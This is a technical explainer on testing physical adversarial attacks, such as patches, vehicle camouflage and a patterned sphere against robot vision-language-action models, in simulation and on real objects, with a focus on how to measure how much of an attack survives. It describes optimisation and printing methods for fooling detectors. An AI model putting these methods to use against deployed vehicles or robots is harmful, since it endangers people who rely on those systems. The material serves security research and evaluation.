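# Testing the same adversarial attack in simulation and in the real world

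## What a paired test compares

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes it give a wrong answer. The model under attack, called the victim model, may be a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image; a detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score; or a control network, which turns camera images into steering commands. Early attacks altered the pixels of a stored image, often too slightly for a person to notice. In a physical attack, the attacker instead alters an object, such as a road sign or a car, and never touches the camera or the software behind it.

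Most physical attacks take one of two forms. An adversarial patch is a flat printed pattern that makes the victim model err when it is in view. Adversarial camouflage covers most of an object's surface and has to work from many directions. Patches are much easier to make. For example, the vehicle-roof decal in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) is flat, removable and printable on adhesive vinyl. But a patch looks very narrow from the side. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason attackers moved on to the whole 3D surface.

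A paired test tries the same attack in simulation and with a physical object to learn how much of the simulated effect remains in the real world. It therefore helps to know how a pattern changes between simulation and the physical test.

### From image file to camera

Camouflage usually begins in a driving simulator. In the procedure Liu and colleagues describe, the open-source simulator CARLA supplies pictures of a vehicle and records the camera position and lighting for each one. A differentiable renderer, which can compute how each pixel would change if the pattern changed, then draws the vehicle with the current pattern on it. The software puts the drawn vehicle back into the picture and runs the detectors on it. It then works out which small change to the pattern would weaken their response, makes that change and repeats the process. The result is an image file that fits one particular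 3D model.

The real object may have a different shape from the simulated one. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, had to fit a pattern made for one digital car onto a Peugeot 307. They matched hood to hood and door to door, rescaled each region separately, and blended the seams. The pattern was also far too coarse for a full-size car, so they enlarged it with a neural network that fills in plausible detail. Each of these steps changed the pattern before it was printed. They printed it on matte film to prevent glare from sunlight, and left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered so the car could still be driven.

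Printing changes a pattern's colours. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports large colour errors in commercial 3D printing that varied from one print to the next. Shrestha and colleagues measured their own printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, then restricted the optimisation to colours the printer could reproduce. This weakened the attack on some victim models, but the restricted pattern did better than the unrestricted one on three of six ordinary segmentation models, which assign each pixel a class from a fixed list.

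A pattern loses detail when it is photographed from a distance. If it has $R$ cells along a side of $s$ metres, and one image pixel covers $g$ metres, then each pixel spans $Rg/s$ cells along one direction. For the aerial decals of Shrestha and colleagues, that is 256 × 0.056 / 2.0, or about seven cells, and the differences among them average out. Software can also remove detail after the photograph is taken. The sign-recognition system in *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) crops the sign from the video frame and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. The weather, the angle of the sun, and the camera's noise and exposure change the image further, so the victim model receives something rather different from the file the optimiser produced.

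### Optimising over many views

The standard answer to all this variation is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. An attacker who optimises a pattern for a single picture tends to get one that stops working when the camera moves a little. So the attacker optimises its average performance over many random views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big]$$

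Here $x$ is the original surface pattern and $x'$ the altered one. $T$ is a set of possible viewing conditions, and $t$ is one drawn from it at random, so $t(x')$ is the altered pattern as it would appear in one picture. The first term rewards patterns that the victim model assigns, on average over the draws, to the attacker's chosen class. The second term penalizes visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Attackers who do not care how odd the pattern looks can drop the second term. In practice, the computer draws a batch of conditions at each step and follows the average gradient.

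For printed 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues sampled from all rotations, multiplied brightness by 0.5 to 2, scaled each colour channel separately by 0.7 to 1.3 to simulate printer error, and added camera noise. They say the method guarantees nothing for conditions outside the range they chose. Covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger visible change to the pattern.

$T$ is the attacker's guess about real-world conditions. If the simulated half draws its test views from the same $T$, as it did for Athalye and colleagues' rendered objects, a high score shows that the optimisation worked under the conditions the attacker assumed. Only the physical half tests how good that guess was.

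### Counting success

Attack success rate is the share of images or runs in which the attacker's goal is met. If the goal is to make a classifier read a turtle as a rifle, and it does so in 40 of 50 photographs, the rate is 80%. Studies differ in which images they count. Suppose a detector finds a clean car from 40 of 50 camera positions, but finds the camouflaged car from only 20 of those 40 and from none of the other 10. Counting all 50 images, the camouflaged car goes undetected in 30, or 60%. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) counts only vehicles that the detector found when clean, which gives 20 of 40, or 50%. In their road tests, Sitawarin and colleagues count only frames in which the system detected a sign. Each choice is defensible, but comparing a physical rate with a simulated one is not very informative if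 the two are defined differently.

Miss rate is the share of real objects that a detector fails to report. If it reports seven of ten cars, its miss rate is 30%. False alarms do not affect the miss rate, but the confidence a detector must have before a box counts does. Di and colleagues set that threshold at 0.25.

Average precision (AP@0.5) also reflects false alarms. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover together. Suppose the test images contain two cars, and the detector reports three boxes: a correct one with confidence 0.9, a wrong one with 0.8 and a correct one with 0.6. Taking only the first box gives a precision (the share of boxes that are correct) of 1 and a recall (the share of cars found) of ½. Taking all three gives a precision of ⅔ and a recall of 1. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision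 against recall, here ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or 0.83. If camouflage lowers the first box's confidence to 0.7, the wrong box ranks highest. The usual convention credits each level of recall with the best precision at that level or higher, so average precision falls to 0.67, even though the detector still finds both cars and the miss rate is still zero.

This measure is unstable with few photographs, because one prediction can change the whole curve. For that reason, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) switched to attack success rate for its small physical test.

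All three numbers need a clean baseline, the victim model's result in the same conditions without the attack, because detectors miss distant or oddly angled objects anyway. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) therefore subtracts the failure rate without the patch from the rate with it. The difference may still overstate the pattern's effect, since any object stuck on a car hides part of the car. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025), a patch of random noise pasted onto photographs of people lowered average precision from 100 to about 92, while a widely used optimised patch lowered it to about 25. Shrestha and colleagues compared every decal with a control of the same size and concluded that most of the raw success against detectors came from the presence of an applied object.

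### Four kinds of test behind two words

Authors use "digital" and "physical" for at least four different experiments.

The simplest simulation pastes the pattern into an existing photograph. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) shows that this ignores the scene's lighting, so a patch pasted onto shaded pavement looks as bright as if it were in sunlight. Software can tilt, shrink and darken the pasted patch, and Sitawarin and colleagues do this with ten random variations of each image file. They call the result "simulated physical attack success", though the test contains neither a 3D scene nor a physical object. Pasting is least accurate at steep angles. In one set of close, oblique views, Yuan and Zhang found that the pasted patch succeeded in about 60% of images, while the printed patch succeeded in 0.2%.

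A rendered 3D scene is the next step up, and Liu and colleagues built their CARLA tool for it. The simulator applies shadow, light and reflection to the patch as it does to everything else in the scene, and the tester can change the weather or the time of day while holding the rest fixed, but the street exists only in the simulator. Papers generally call this digital too, so the reader has to check whether a "digital" score comes from a pasted patch or a rendered one.

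In the third kind, somebody makes the object and photographs it, but these tests differ in which real-world conditions they include. Di and colleagues parked their car outdoors facing north, south, east and west in turn, and each time photographed it from all around at two distances and from a rooftop. Bagley and colleagues showed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, in a laboratory with controlled light, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The screen let them swap patches without moving anything, and it also meant the test left out the effects of printing. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* projected the camouflaged images onto 3D-printed car models and photographed them with a phone close to the projector's axis, so the viewpoint hardly varied.

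The fourth kind is the closed loop, in which the victim model's output moves the vehicle or robot, which changes what the camera records next. It can run in a simulator or on a real machine. Still images cannot replace it, because a detector's mistake must pass through the rest of the system before it affects the vehicle. Tracking software may retain a stop sign through several frames in which the detector misses it, so the car still stops. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) therefore scores attacks by outcomes such as collision rates, with tracking, planning and control running. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that some attacks that hide objects from a detector have no effect on the vehicle's behaviour. Small machines make physical closed-loop tests affordable. *Two is Better Than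 One* (2023) describes one common platform, the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car with a matching simulator.

### Three degrees of pairing

A paper can include both a simulated and a physical experiment without allowing a comparison between them. Whether they can be compared depends on what the two experiments have in common.

Sometimes the simulated and real tests share only the attack. Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Talk Proposal*, printed a T-shirt that made a detector report its wearer as a bird with 98% confidence. They then put the same pattern on a pedestrian in CARLA and again got a bird at 98%, though only from a limited set of camera positions. Each figure comes from a single picture, so neither measures how often the attack works. The two tests in *DARTS* also share the victim model, but not the same set of attacks. In simulation, altered traffic signs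 succeeded in 36.65% of the randomly varied images, over 440 attacks, compared with 92.82% on the road. The road test used two signs, which Sitawarin and colleagues had picked because they did well in simulation, so the higher figure does not mean that real conditions strengthened the attack.

A closer pairing uses the same attack, victim model and range of conditions in both tests. *R-PGA* (2026) roughly does this. Its simulated images come from a camera placed around a car in CARLA, and its photographs show a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 from what the paper calls "analogous" views. Average scores on two such sets can be compared fairly if the ranges match. But no photograph has a matching render, so if the physical score is lower, one cannot tell whether the cause is the ink or a few more photographs taken from a bad angle.

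The closest pairing matches camera poses image by image. Yuan and Zhang photographed real objects such as a stop sign and a laptop, rebuilt each scene as a 3D model from the photographs, and added the patch to the model. They also printed the patch, stuck it on the real object and photographed it again. For each new photograph, they estimated the camera's pose and rendered the model from that pose. The two images share a viewpoint, apart from errors in the estimate, so researchers can look for other causes of any difference between them.

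### Why the physical half is small, and why it is needed

Collecting matched photographs is laborious, as is the rest of physical testing. Di and colleagues list the cost and time of wrapping a whole car, along with uncontrolled weather and light. They took their clean and camouflaged photographs about a week apart because the film had to be made and fitted. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) used an ordinary HP colour printer, citing budget and time, and took 100 photographs per pattern. Safety also limits driving tests, because repeating an attack from many approaches can mean repeating a dangerous situation. Yuan and Zhang rendered more than 2,400 images per scene in 87 scenes, but their printed patches appear in only seven scenes, with about 305 images each.

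Printing can change which attack is strongest and which model is weakest, so a physical score can't be estimated by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated one. Two studies of ballot-reading software show this, even though their physical step is only to print a page and scan it, which keeps the page flat under constant light, unlike conditions on a street. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), the strongest attacks on image files were those that limit either the largest change to any pixel or the sum of the squared changes. After printing and scanning, an attack that limits the plain sum of the changes was strongest against three of the four models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), two networks that were highly vulnerable to altered files were not especially vulnerable to printed ones, while a simpler model failed against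 both.

A paired test with few physical trials may not show whether an attack works as well in the real world as in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues' simulated decal had a success rate of 0.121. Their photographs of printed decals showed no detectable effect, but there were so few photographs that the true rate could have been as high as 0.133. The attack could therefore do nothing outdoors or work as well as it did in simulation.

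## How to calculate how much of an attack survives

Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 clean cars and 70 of 100 camouflaged ones in a simulator. Outdoors, it misses 40 of 100 clean cars and 76 of 100 camouflaged ones. The detector misses more camouflaged cars outdoors, so by that count the camouflage works slightly better there. But the camouflage adds only 36 misses outdoors, compared with 60 in the simulator, so by that count it has lost 40% of its effect. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who reports a loss has to say how they calculated it.

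### Four measures

Let $c$ be the victim model's failure rate without the attack and $a$ its failure rate with it. A failure is whatever outcome the attacker wants, such as a missed car or a dropped bottle. The attack effect is $e = a - c$. Dividing it by the clean success rate gives the relative effect, $r = e/(1-c)$, which is the share of the model's successes that the attack removes. The subscripts $s$ and $p$ mark the simulated and physical tests.

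| Measure | Formula | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in raw rates | $a_p - a_s$ | 76 − 70 = +6 points |
| Difference in attack effects | $e_p - e_s$ | 36 − 60 = −24 points |
| Retained share | $e_p / e_s$ | 36 / 60 = 60% |
| Comparison of relative effects | $r_p$ against $r_s$ | 60% against 67% |

The difference in raw rates shows whether the simulator predicted how often the model would fail with the attack present. It works well enough when clean failures are very rare. In the physical check by Yuan and Zhang, the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, which a clean object seldom gets by accident. The printed patch succeeded in 45.26% of photographs and the rendered patch in 45.96% of matching images. They subtract the difference from 100% and report 99.30% consistency. Part of that agreement comes from errors that cancel. In nearly head-on views, the rendered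 patch succeeded less often than the printed one from less than a metre away (58.55% against 62.57%), but much more often beyond 3 metres (42.17% against 24.70%). Consistency beyond 3 metres is still 83%, even though the printed patch had only 59% of the rendered patch's success rate, because a difference in percentage points always looks small when both rates are low.

Raw rates are much less informative for attacks that hide an object, because detectors miss clean objects too. Liu and colleagues count a success whenever the detector's confidence in the camouflaged car falls below 50%. Against the detectors they had used to make the pattern, the success rate was 76.81% in CARLA and 65.71% on a 1:18 model car. They describe the decrease as "approximately 10%", but it is 11 percentage points, or 14% of the simulated rate. They give no clean failure rate for the model car, and the share of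 the effect that survives depends heavily on that rate. If the detectors missed 5% of clean cars in CARLA and 20% of clean model cars, the camouflage kept 64% of its effect, but if those two rates were swapped, it kept 107%.

The difference in attack effects excludes the clean failures, but it doesn't show what proportion of the effect was lost. A loss of 24 points is nearly all of a 25-point simulated effect but less than half of a 60-point one. The retained share accounts for this by dividing the physical effect by the simulated effect, though the ratio becomes erratic when the simulated effect is small. For someone assessing danger, the physical effect $e_p$ may be the most useful number, because it is the number of extra failures the pattern causes per hundred encounters.

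The relative effect takes account of how many successes the attack could have spoiled. In the example, the detector found 90 clean cars in the simulator but only 60 outdoors. The camouflage hid two thirds of the former number and three fifths of the latter, so most of the apparent loss comes from the detector's own trouble outdoors. The retained share splits exactly into these two parts:

$$\frac{e_p}{e_s} \;=\; \frac{r_p}{r_s} \times \frac{1-c_p}{1-c_s}$$

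Here the product is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60. The first factor compares how well the attack works against a model that would otherwise succeed, and the second compares the model's success rates without an attack. If those rates are the same in simulation and in the real world, the second factor is 1 and the two measures give the same result.

The relative effect can also be misleading. If a detector finds clean cars outdoors only from easy angles, the attack can disrupt only those detections, which may be the hardest to disrupt. A fall in $r$ could come from that selection rather than from the printing or the light.

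The relative effect also differs slightly from a success rate that counts only objects the model detected when clean. Suppose a detector finds the clean car in 50 of 100 positions. With camouflage, it misses the car in 25 of those positions but finds it in 5 where it had missed the clean car. The success rate among cleanly detected cars is 25/50, or 50%. The relative effect is 20/50, or 40%, because the 5 new detections offset 5 of the 25 losses.

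### Poor baselines and ceilings

A victim model trained on photographs may do badly in a simulator even without an attack. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, the main victim model, which combines six camera views into a map of the surroundings, had a clean average precision of only 0.309 on CARLA images. Brief training on 500 separate simulated samples raised it to 0.618. Camouflage lowered the original model's score to 0.080 and the retrained model's to 0.191. The attack effect was therefore 0.229 before retraining and 0.427 after it, while the relative effect fell only slightly, from 74% to 69%.

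The retained share would depend almost entirely on which version the tester used as the denominator. For example, a physical effect of 0.30 would be 131% of the first and 70% of the second. Retraining gives a better baseline, but it also changes the victim model. If the physical test then uses the original network, the simulated and physical tests no longer measure the attack against the same model.

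A different problem is that the failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so attacks of different strengths can get nearly the same score when they are all close to that limit. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared patches against a model that controls a robot arm. Three older attacks looked interchangeable, scoring 99.5%, 99.8% and 100%. When the patches were made on a different model, trained on footage of real robots, the same three attacks scored 78.8%, 86.6% and 100%.

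Their table is also easy to misread. The second set of scores is labelled "Physical", but all of them come from a simulator. The label refers to the model on which they made the patches, which is based on real footage. Dividing 78.8 by 99.5 therefore doesn't show how much of the attack survives in the real world. The study includes a real-robot demonstration, but gives no success rates for it.

### Average precision in one half, success rate in the other

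Many papers use different measures for digital and physical tests. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) lists six well-known patch methods. All six papers score the digital attack by mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over object classes. Two also report an attack success rate, but only for physical tests. No formula converts between these two scores, so none of the four measures of survival applies.

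Average precision can fall while the detector still finds every car, as the two-car example in the previous section showed. It also may not change even when an attack succeeds, as *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) warned. One reason this can happen is that average precision depends on the order of the confidence scores and not on their size. If a pattern lowers the score of every correct box from 0.9 to 0.2 and no wrong box scores higher, average precision stays perfect, but a car that ignores boxes below 0.25 would detect nothing.

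The multi-camera study shows how misleading it can be to compare simulated and physical results directly. An older camouflage called CNCA lowered average precision in simulation by only 8%, from 0.618 to 0.567, but had a 30% success rate on a real Audi. The study's own camouflage lowered simulated average precision by 69% and had a physical success rate of 49.6%. A direct comparison would make the older pattern look almost four times as strong outdoors and the newer one more than a quarter weaker, but the two scores use different tests. The simulated score counts a box as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, while the physical score requires the box to overlap the true one by at least half. A box in the right place with the wrong length or heading can therefore count as correct in simulation but not in the physical test. The physical rate also includes only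 cars that the model detected when clean, and the study does not report how many there were. A success rate of 49.6% would mean about 45 extra misses per hundred cars if the model detected 90% of the clean Audis, but only about 25 if it detected 50%.

Two success rates may not be comparable if they use different confidence thresholds. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* reports 100% physical success on three to five images per setting. For its street-level images, a detection counted only if it scored above 0.806, because that threshold had worked best on validation images. In one of the two street-level settings, the camouflaged cars scored up to about 0.7. Some of them might have counted as detected at the 0.5 threshold that Liu and colleagues use.

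### The adversarial sphere

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports enough numbers to calculate all four measures for one attack. The attack targets RDT and Pi0, two vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The attack is a patterned sphere with a 3 cm radius that lies somewhere in the robot's workspace.

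They made the pattern in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. They did not have access to the models' gradients, so they estimated which way to change the pattern. At each step they nudged every pixel up or down at random, ran the task with those nudges and with the opposite ones, and used the difference between the two outcomes to update the pattern. The score they optimised gave most weight to making the task fail, and some to moving the arm off its normal path and making it change direction abruptly. The pattern had to work on both models and from any side, so they also rotated, rescaled and recoloured it at random.

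The simulated half covers 13 tasks in two modes. Easy mode has a clean table, while Hard mode adds random lighting, random materials and irrelevant objects. The physical half repeats five of the tasks on a real Aloha robot with two arms and three cameras, using a 3D-printed version of the sphere with the pattern applied. The five tasks are grabbing a roller, adjusting a bottle, picking up two bottles, placing a burger and fries, and pressing a stapler.

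A fair comparison needs the same five tasks in simulation and in the real world, so the figures below come from the rows for individual tasks. The printed averages cover all 13 simulated tasks, and some don't match the rows they summarize. For example, the table gives RDT's average clean success in Easy mode as 57.1%, but the rows average 59.5%.

| Average over the five tasks | RDT, simulated (Easy) | RDT, real | Pi0, simulated (Easy) | Pi0, real |
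|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the sphere | 58.0% | 43.2% | 75.8% | 60.2% |
| Success with the sphere | 26.6% | 17.6% | 37.2% | 28.4% |
| Failure with the sphere | 73.4% | 82.4% | 62.8% | 71.6% |
| Attack effect, in points | 31.4 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 31.8 |
| Relative effect | 54% | 59% | 51% | 53% |

The raw failure rate under attack was higher in the real world than in simulation, by 9.0 points for RDT and 8.8 for Pi0. The attack effect was smaller in the real world, by 5.8 and 6.8 points, so about 82% of it was retained for both models. The relative effect did not shrink. The sphere removed 54% of RDT's successes in simulation and 59% on the real robot, and 51% and 53% of Pi0's.

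Splitting the retained share into two factors explains the disagreement. For RDT, the share is 1.09 × 0.74. The 1.09 means the sphere was slightly better on the real robot than in simulation at spoiling runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The 0.74 means the real robot had fewer such runs, because RDT completed only 43.2% of real tasks even without the sphere. For Pi0, the factors are 1.04 and 0.79. The lost fifth therefore comes entirely from the models' poorer clean performance on the real robot, not from printing or lighting weakening the pattern.

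That conclusion depends on using Easy mode for the simulation results. Yang and colleagues do not say which mode they used, but their transfer rates for the individual tasks match only the Easy figures. In Hard mode, the sphere lowers the five-task success rate from 36.0% to 2.2% for RDT and from 36.6% to 2.4% for Pi0. These are relative effects of 94% and 93%, close to the maximum, so the real-world effects of 59% and 53% are a large loss. The retained share shows a much smaller loss, at 76% for RDT and 93% for Pi0, because the attack had so few successes to remove in Hard mode. Both models' clean success rates on the real robot fall between their Easy and Hard figures, so neither mode is obviously the right comparison.

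The Hard figures also show why one should average the effects across tasks before dividing. Yang and colleagues instead computed a ratio for each task and averaged the ratios. This makes little difference with the Easy figures, but with the Hard figures it would raise Pi0's average ratio from 93% to 204%. Pi0 placed the burger and fries in only 6% of clean Hard runs, so the sphere could lower its success rate by at most 6 percentage points in simulation. On the real robot, the sphere lowered it by 34 points, which gives that task a ratio of 567%.

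The study's text wrongly describes success rates as having "dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%" compared with simulation. Those figures are the transfer rates, meaning the share of the attack's effect that remained in the real world. If RDT's real-world success rate had dropped by 81.4% from its clean level, it would have been about 8%, not 17.6%.

Yang and colleagues do not state how many runs they made on the real robot. For the simulations, they mention ten random seeds per task, but ten pass-or-fail runs can't produce a success rate of 83%, so each seed must cover a batch of runs of unknown size. The counts matter because the ten transfer rates, for five tasks and two models, are surprisingly close, all between 79% and 84%. With 100 real runs per condition, chance alone would typically shift a single task's rate by 13 to 26 points, so a reader can't tell how the rates came out so close together.

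The study also didn't test a plain sphere. Its clean runs had no sphere, so the measured effect combines the pattern with the presence of an unfamiliar object. Models of this kind can be sensitive to harmless objects. In tests by Han and colleagues, the main victim model failed 23.5% of its simulated tasks without a patch and 39.5% with an ordinary-looking patch that nobody had optimised. With one of the weaker attacks, it failed 42.3%, which is about 19 points more than with no patch but only about 3 more than with the harmless patch. In two of the four groups of tasks, that attack caused fewer failures than the harmless patch.

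Some indirect evidence from the simulated half of the sphere study suggests that the pattern matters. Yang and colleagues also tried weaker patterns. One optimised only for abrupt movements lowered RDT's success by 8.2 points over the 13 Easy tasks, compared with 32.3 for the full attack. A plain sphere would probably do no more than that weak pattern. No such comparison exists for the real robot. If a plain sphere lowered RDT's success by 8 points in both simulation and reality, the pattern itself would have kept 75% of its effect. If the plain sphere lowered it by 15 points in reality instead, the pattern would have kept only 45%.

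### The numbers a paired test must report

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) comes fairly close to adequate reporting in its physical half. It used a printed patch 18 cm square and ran two real tasks 50 times each with and without it. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. The study defines attack success as one minus the success rate under attack, which would give 88% and 92%, but the same calculation gives 28% and 42% when there is no patch. Because the study reports success rates without the patch, a reader can calculate that success fell by 60 and 50 percentage points, or by 83% and 86% in relative terms. However, the simulated half uses different tasks, so the retained share can't be calculated, and the physical half has no harmless patch for comparison.

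For each victim model, and for each task or viewing condition, a paired test should give at least the following for both halves:

- the number of trials and the number of failures without the attack
- the same two numbers with the attack
- the same two numbers with a harmless object of the same size and shape, in the same place
- the definition of failure, including any confidence or overlap threshold, which must be identical in both halves.

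That comes to twelve counts per condition, which is enough to compute all four measures, with confidence intervals, for the whole attack and for the pattern alone. If the images match pose by pose, the results should also include how many cases changed from success to failure and how many changed the other way.

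## Tests on printed scale-model cars

Most physical tests of adversarial camouflage use a model car, which fits on a table, costs far less than wrapping a real vehicle, and can be photographed from every side. Researchers optimise a pattern on a simulated car, print it, stick it on the model and run ordinary detectors on the photographs. None of the studies below reports all twelve counts, but three give average precision for clean and camouflaged cars in both the simulated and real-world tests, which is enough to calculate a retained share.

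### From CARLA to the model

In *RAUCA*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) placed an Audi E-Tron in CARLA and took 40,960 pictures of it from 5 to 20 metres away, under 16 combinations of sun height and fog. They optimised the pattern against the detector YOLOv3 in the usual rendering loop, with a separate network that transferred the light, shadow and fog of the original picture onto the rendered car.

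At each step, the software scored each predicted box by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the box's overlap with the true box, the detector's confidence that the box contains an object, and its confidence that the object is a car. If $h$ is the highest score in a picture, the optimiser tries to reduce

$$-\log(1-h)$$

This loss is close to zero when $h$ is small and rises steeply as $h$ approaches 1, so the pictures in which the detector is most certain influence the pattern most. A second term with a small weight penalizes abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels.

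In simulation, they put the finished pattern on the car in CARLA and took about 7,600 new pictures at other locations in the same 16 weather conditions. For the physical test, they printed the pattern and stuck it on an official 1:12 model of the same car. They photographed the model with a phone from eight directions, three elevation angles and three distances, in two outdoor places and at three times of day, for a total of 432 photographs. They took another 120 on a tabletop road, with a smoke machine for fog. They then repeated all of this with an uncovered model and four older camouflages.

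Those four appear in nearly every later study. DAS (2021) covers only part of the car and tries to draw less attention from both the detector and human observers. FCA (2022) covers the whole body. Both are UV maps, flat images in which each point corresponds to one place on the car's surface. DTA (2022) and ACTIVE (2023) are square tiles that repeat across the car. A tile can go on any vehicle, but the experimenter has to choose its printed size and where the repeats begin. RAUCA, the pattern that Zhou and colleagues made, is also a UV map.

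Later work mostly changes the optimisation and keeps the same physical test. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* creates its camouflage, FPA, with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. A distant camera samples only scattered points of the pattern, so the points between them get no update. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) therefore copies each update to its unsampled neighbours. It also removes from each view's update whatever repeats or contradicts the updates from harder views. Later papers call the result GCAC.

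*R-PGA* stores the car's colour separately from the light falling on it, so the software can relight the car during optimisation. It also keeps a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and light, and samples the difficult ones more often. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimises the pattern against four detectors at once, chosen because they respond differently to changes in it.

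### Stickers, film or a 3D print

Ordinary colour prints are the cheapest covering. The FPA study printed its pattern on an office printer, cut out the pieces and glued them to the matching parts of a 1:24 Audi Q5. Its loss function includes the distance between each colour in the pattern and the nearest printable colour, to limit colour errors from printing. Prints are quick to replace, so the same car can be used to test several patterns. But a flat sheet doesn't stretch over a curved bonnet or wheel arch, and cutting it to fit removes or displaces part of the pattern.

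Liu and colleagues printed their pattern on aluminized matte PET film and covered a 1:18 factory model with it. The metal layer probably stops the model's own paint from showing through. Film still leaves seams and has to fit a body that the simulator may not have reproduced exactly. The mismatch between the simulated car and the model seems to have been larger in the FPA study. It took its CARLA images from the dataset used for FCA, which shows an Audi E-Tron, but its model car was an Audi Q5.

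A full-colour 3D print would avoid that mismatch, because the body and the pattern come from the same file. It also has no seams and needs no trimming. Its drawback is poorer colour accuracy, which was a problem for Athalye and colleagues. A printed body also needs convincing windows and tyres, or detectors may miss it even without camouflage. None of the studies in the table used a full-colour print or tried the same pattern in two materials, so we can't tell from them how much the covering weakens the attack.

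### How much survived

The table shows results for each study's own camouflage. Plain decimals are AP@0.5, where lower means a stronger attack. The percentages for Liu and colleagues are attack success rates. A dash marks a figure the study does not report.

| Study | Model and covering | Photographs per pattern | Places and distances | Detector | CARLA, clean → camouflaged | Model, clean → camouflaged | Retained share |
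|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1:12 Audi E-Tron, stickers | 552 | 2 outdoors, 1 tabletop; 5–15 cm | YOLOv3 | 0.700 → 0.304 | 0.770 → 0.195 | 145% |
| *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* | 1:24 Audi Q5, glued prints | 100 | 3 places, 3 distances | YOLOv5 | 0.979 → 0.088 | 0.995 → 0.442 | 62% |
| | | | | SSD | 0.846 → 0.179 | 0.930 → 0.263 | 100% |
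| | | | | Faster R-CNN | 0.839 → 0.319 | 0.995 → 0.529 | 90% |
| | | | | DETR | 0.969 → 0.286 | 0.985 → 0.315 | 98% |
| *R-PGA* | 1:24 Audi Q5, stickers | about 1,200 | 3 light levels; 20–50 cm | YOLOv3 | 0.525 → 0.023 | 0.913 → 0.284 | 125% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 factory model, PET film | – | varied | The 4 used in optimisation | – → 76.81% | – → 65.71% | – |
| | | | | Convolutional | – → 82.08% | – → 72.76% | – |
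| | | | | Transformer | – → 79.99% | – → 70.63% | – |
| Liang and colleagues | 1:24 Audi E-Tron, printed | – | 3 distances | YOLOv3 | 0.902 → 0.022 | plotted only | – |

Two of the retained shares are well above 100%, for different reasons. In *R-PGA*, the clean car scored only 0.525 in CARLA. The simulated pictures included darkness, fog, distances up to 20 metres and camera angles up to directly overhead, many of which make detection hard whatever the paint. The photographs show the model at close range from 30° and 60° above the horizontal, and the clean model scored 0.913, so the attack had much more average precision to remove. It removed 96% of the clean score in CARLA and 69% on the model. The retained share of 125% is the ratio of those two percentages, 0.72, multiplied by the ratio of the clean scores, 1.74. The 0.72 is the better measure of how well the pattern transferred, and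 it means the pattern lost more than a quarter of its strength.

Zhou and colleagues' clean scores are much closer together, 0.700 and 0.770, so the same split gives 1.32 × 1.10. Here the pattern did work better on the model car than in the simulator. FCA, DTA and ACTIVE also worked better on the model, and CNCA, the camouflage from the previous section, lowered YOLOv3's score more on a 1:12 E-Tron than in CARLA. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their real camera positions were easier for the attacker. That could be right, but the elevation angles were similar: 0°, 30° and 60° for the photographs, against 0°, 22.5°, 45° and 67.5° in CARLA. The weather could also explain the difference, because three quarters of the simulated weathers included fog, some dense enough to hide much of the pattern, while fog counts for a quarter of the physical average.

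Camera angle can change a result by this much, as Liang and colleagues found in CARLA with YOLOv3. With RAUCA on the car, average precision was 0.387 when the camera was level with it, 0.050 at 10° and zero at 60°. With ACTIVE, it fell from 0.652 at level to zero at 45°. They attribute this to the tyres, which are visible from a level camera, carry no camouflage and are strong evidence of a car. A camera in a following vehicle is nearly level with the car ahead, so the photographs in *R-PGA*, all taken from 30° or 60°, leave out the view that matters most on the road and is probably hardest for the attacker.

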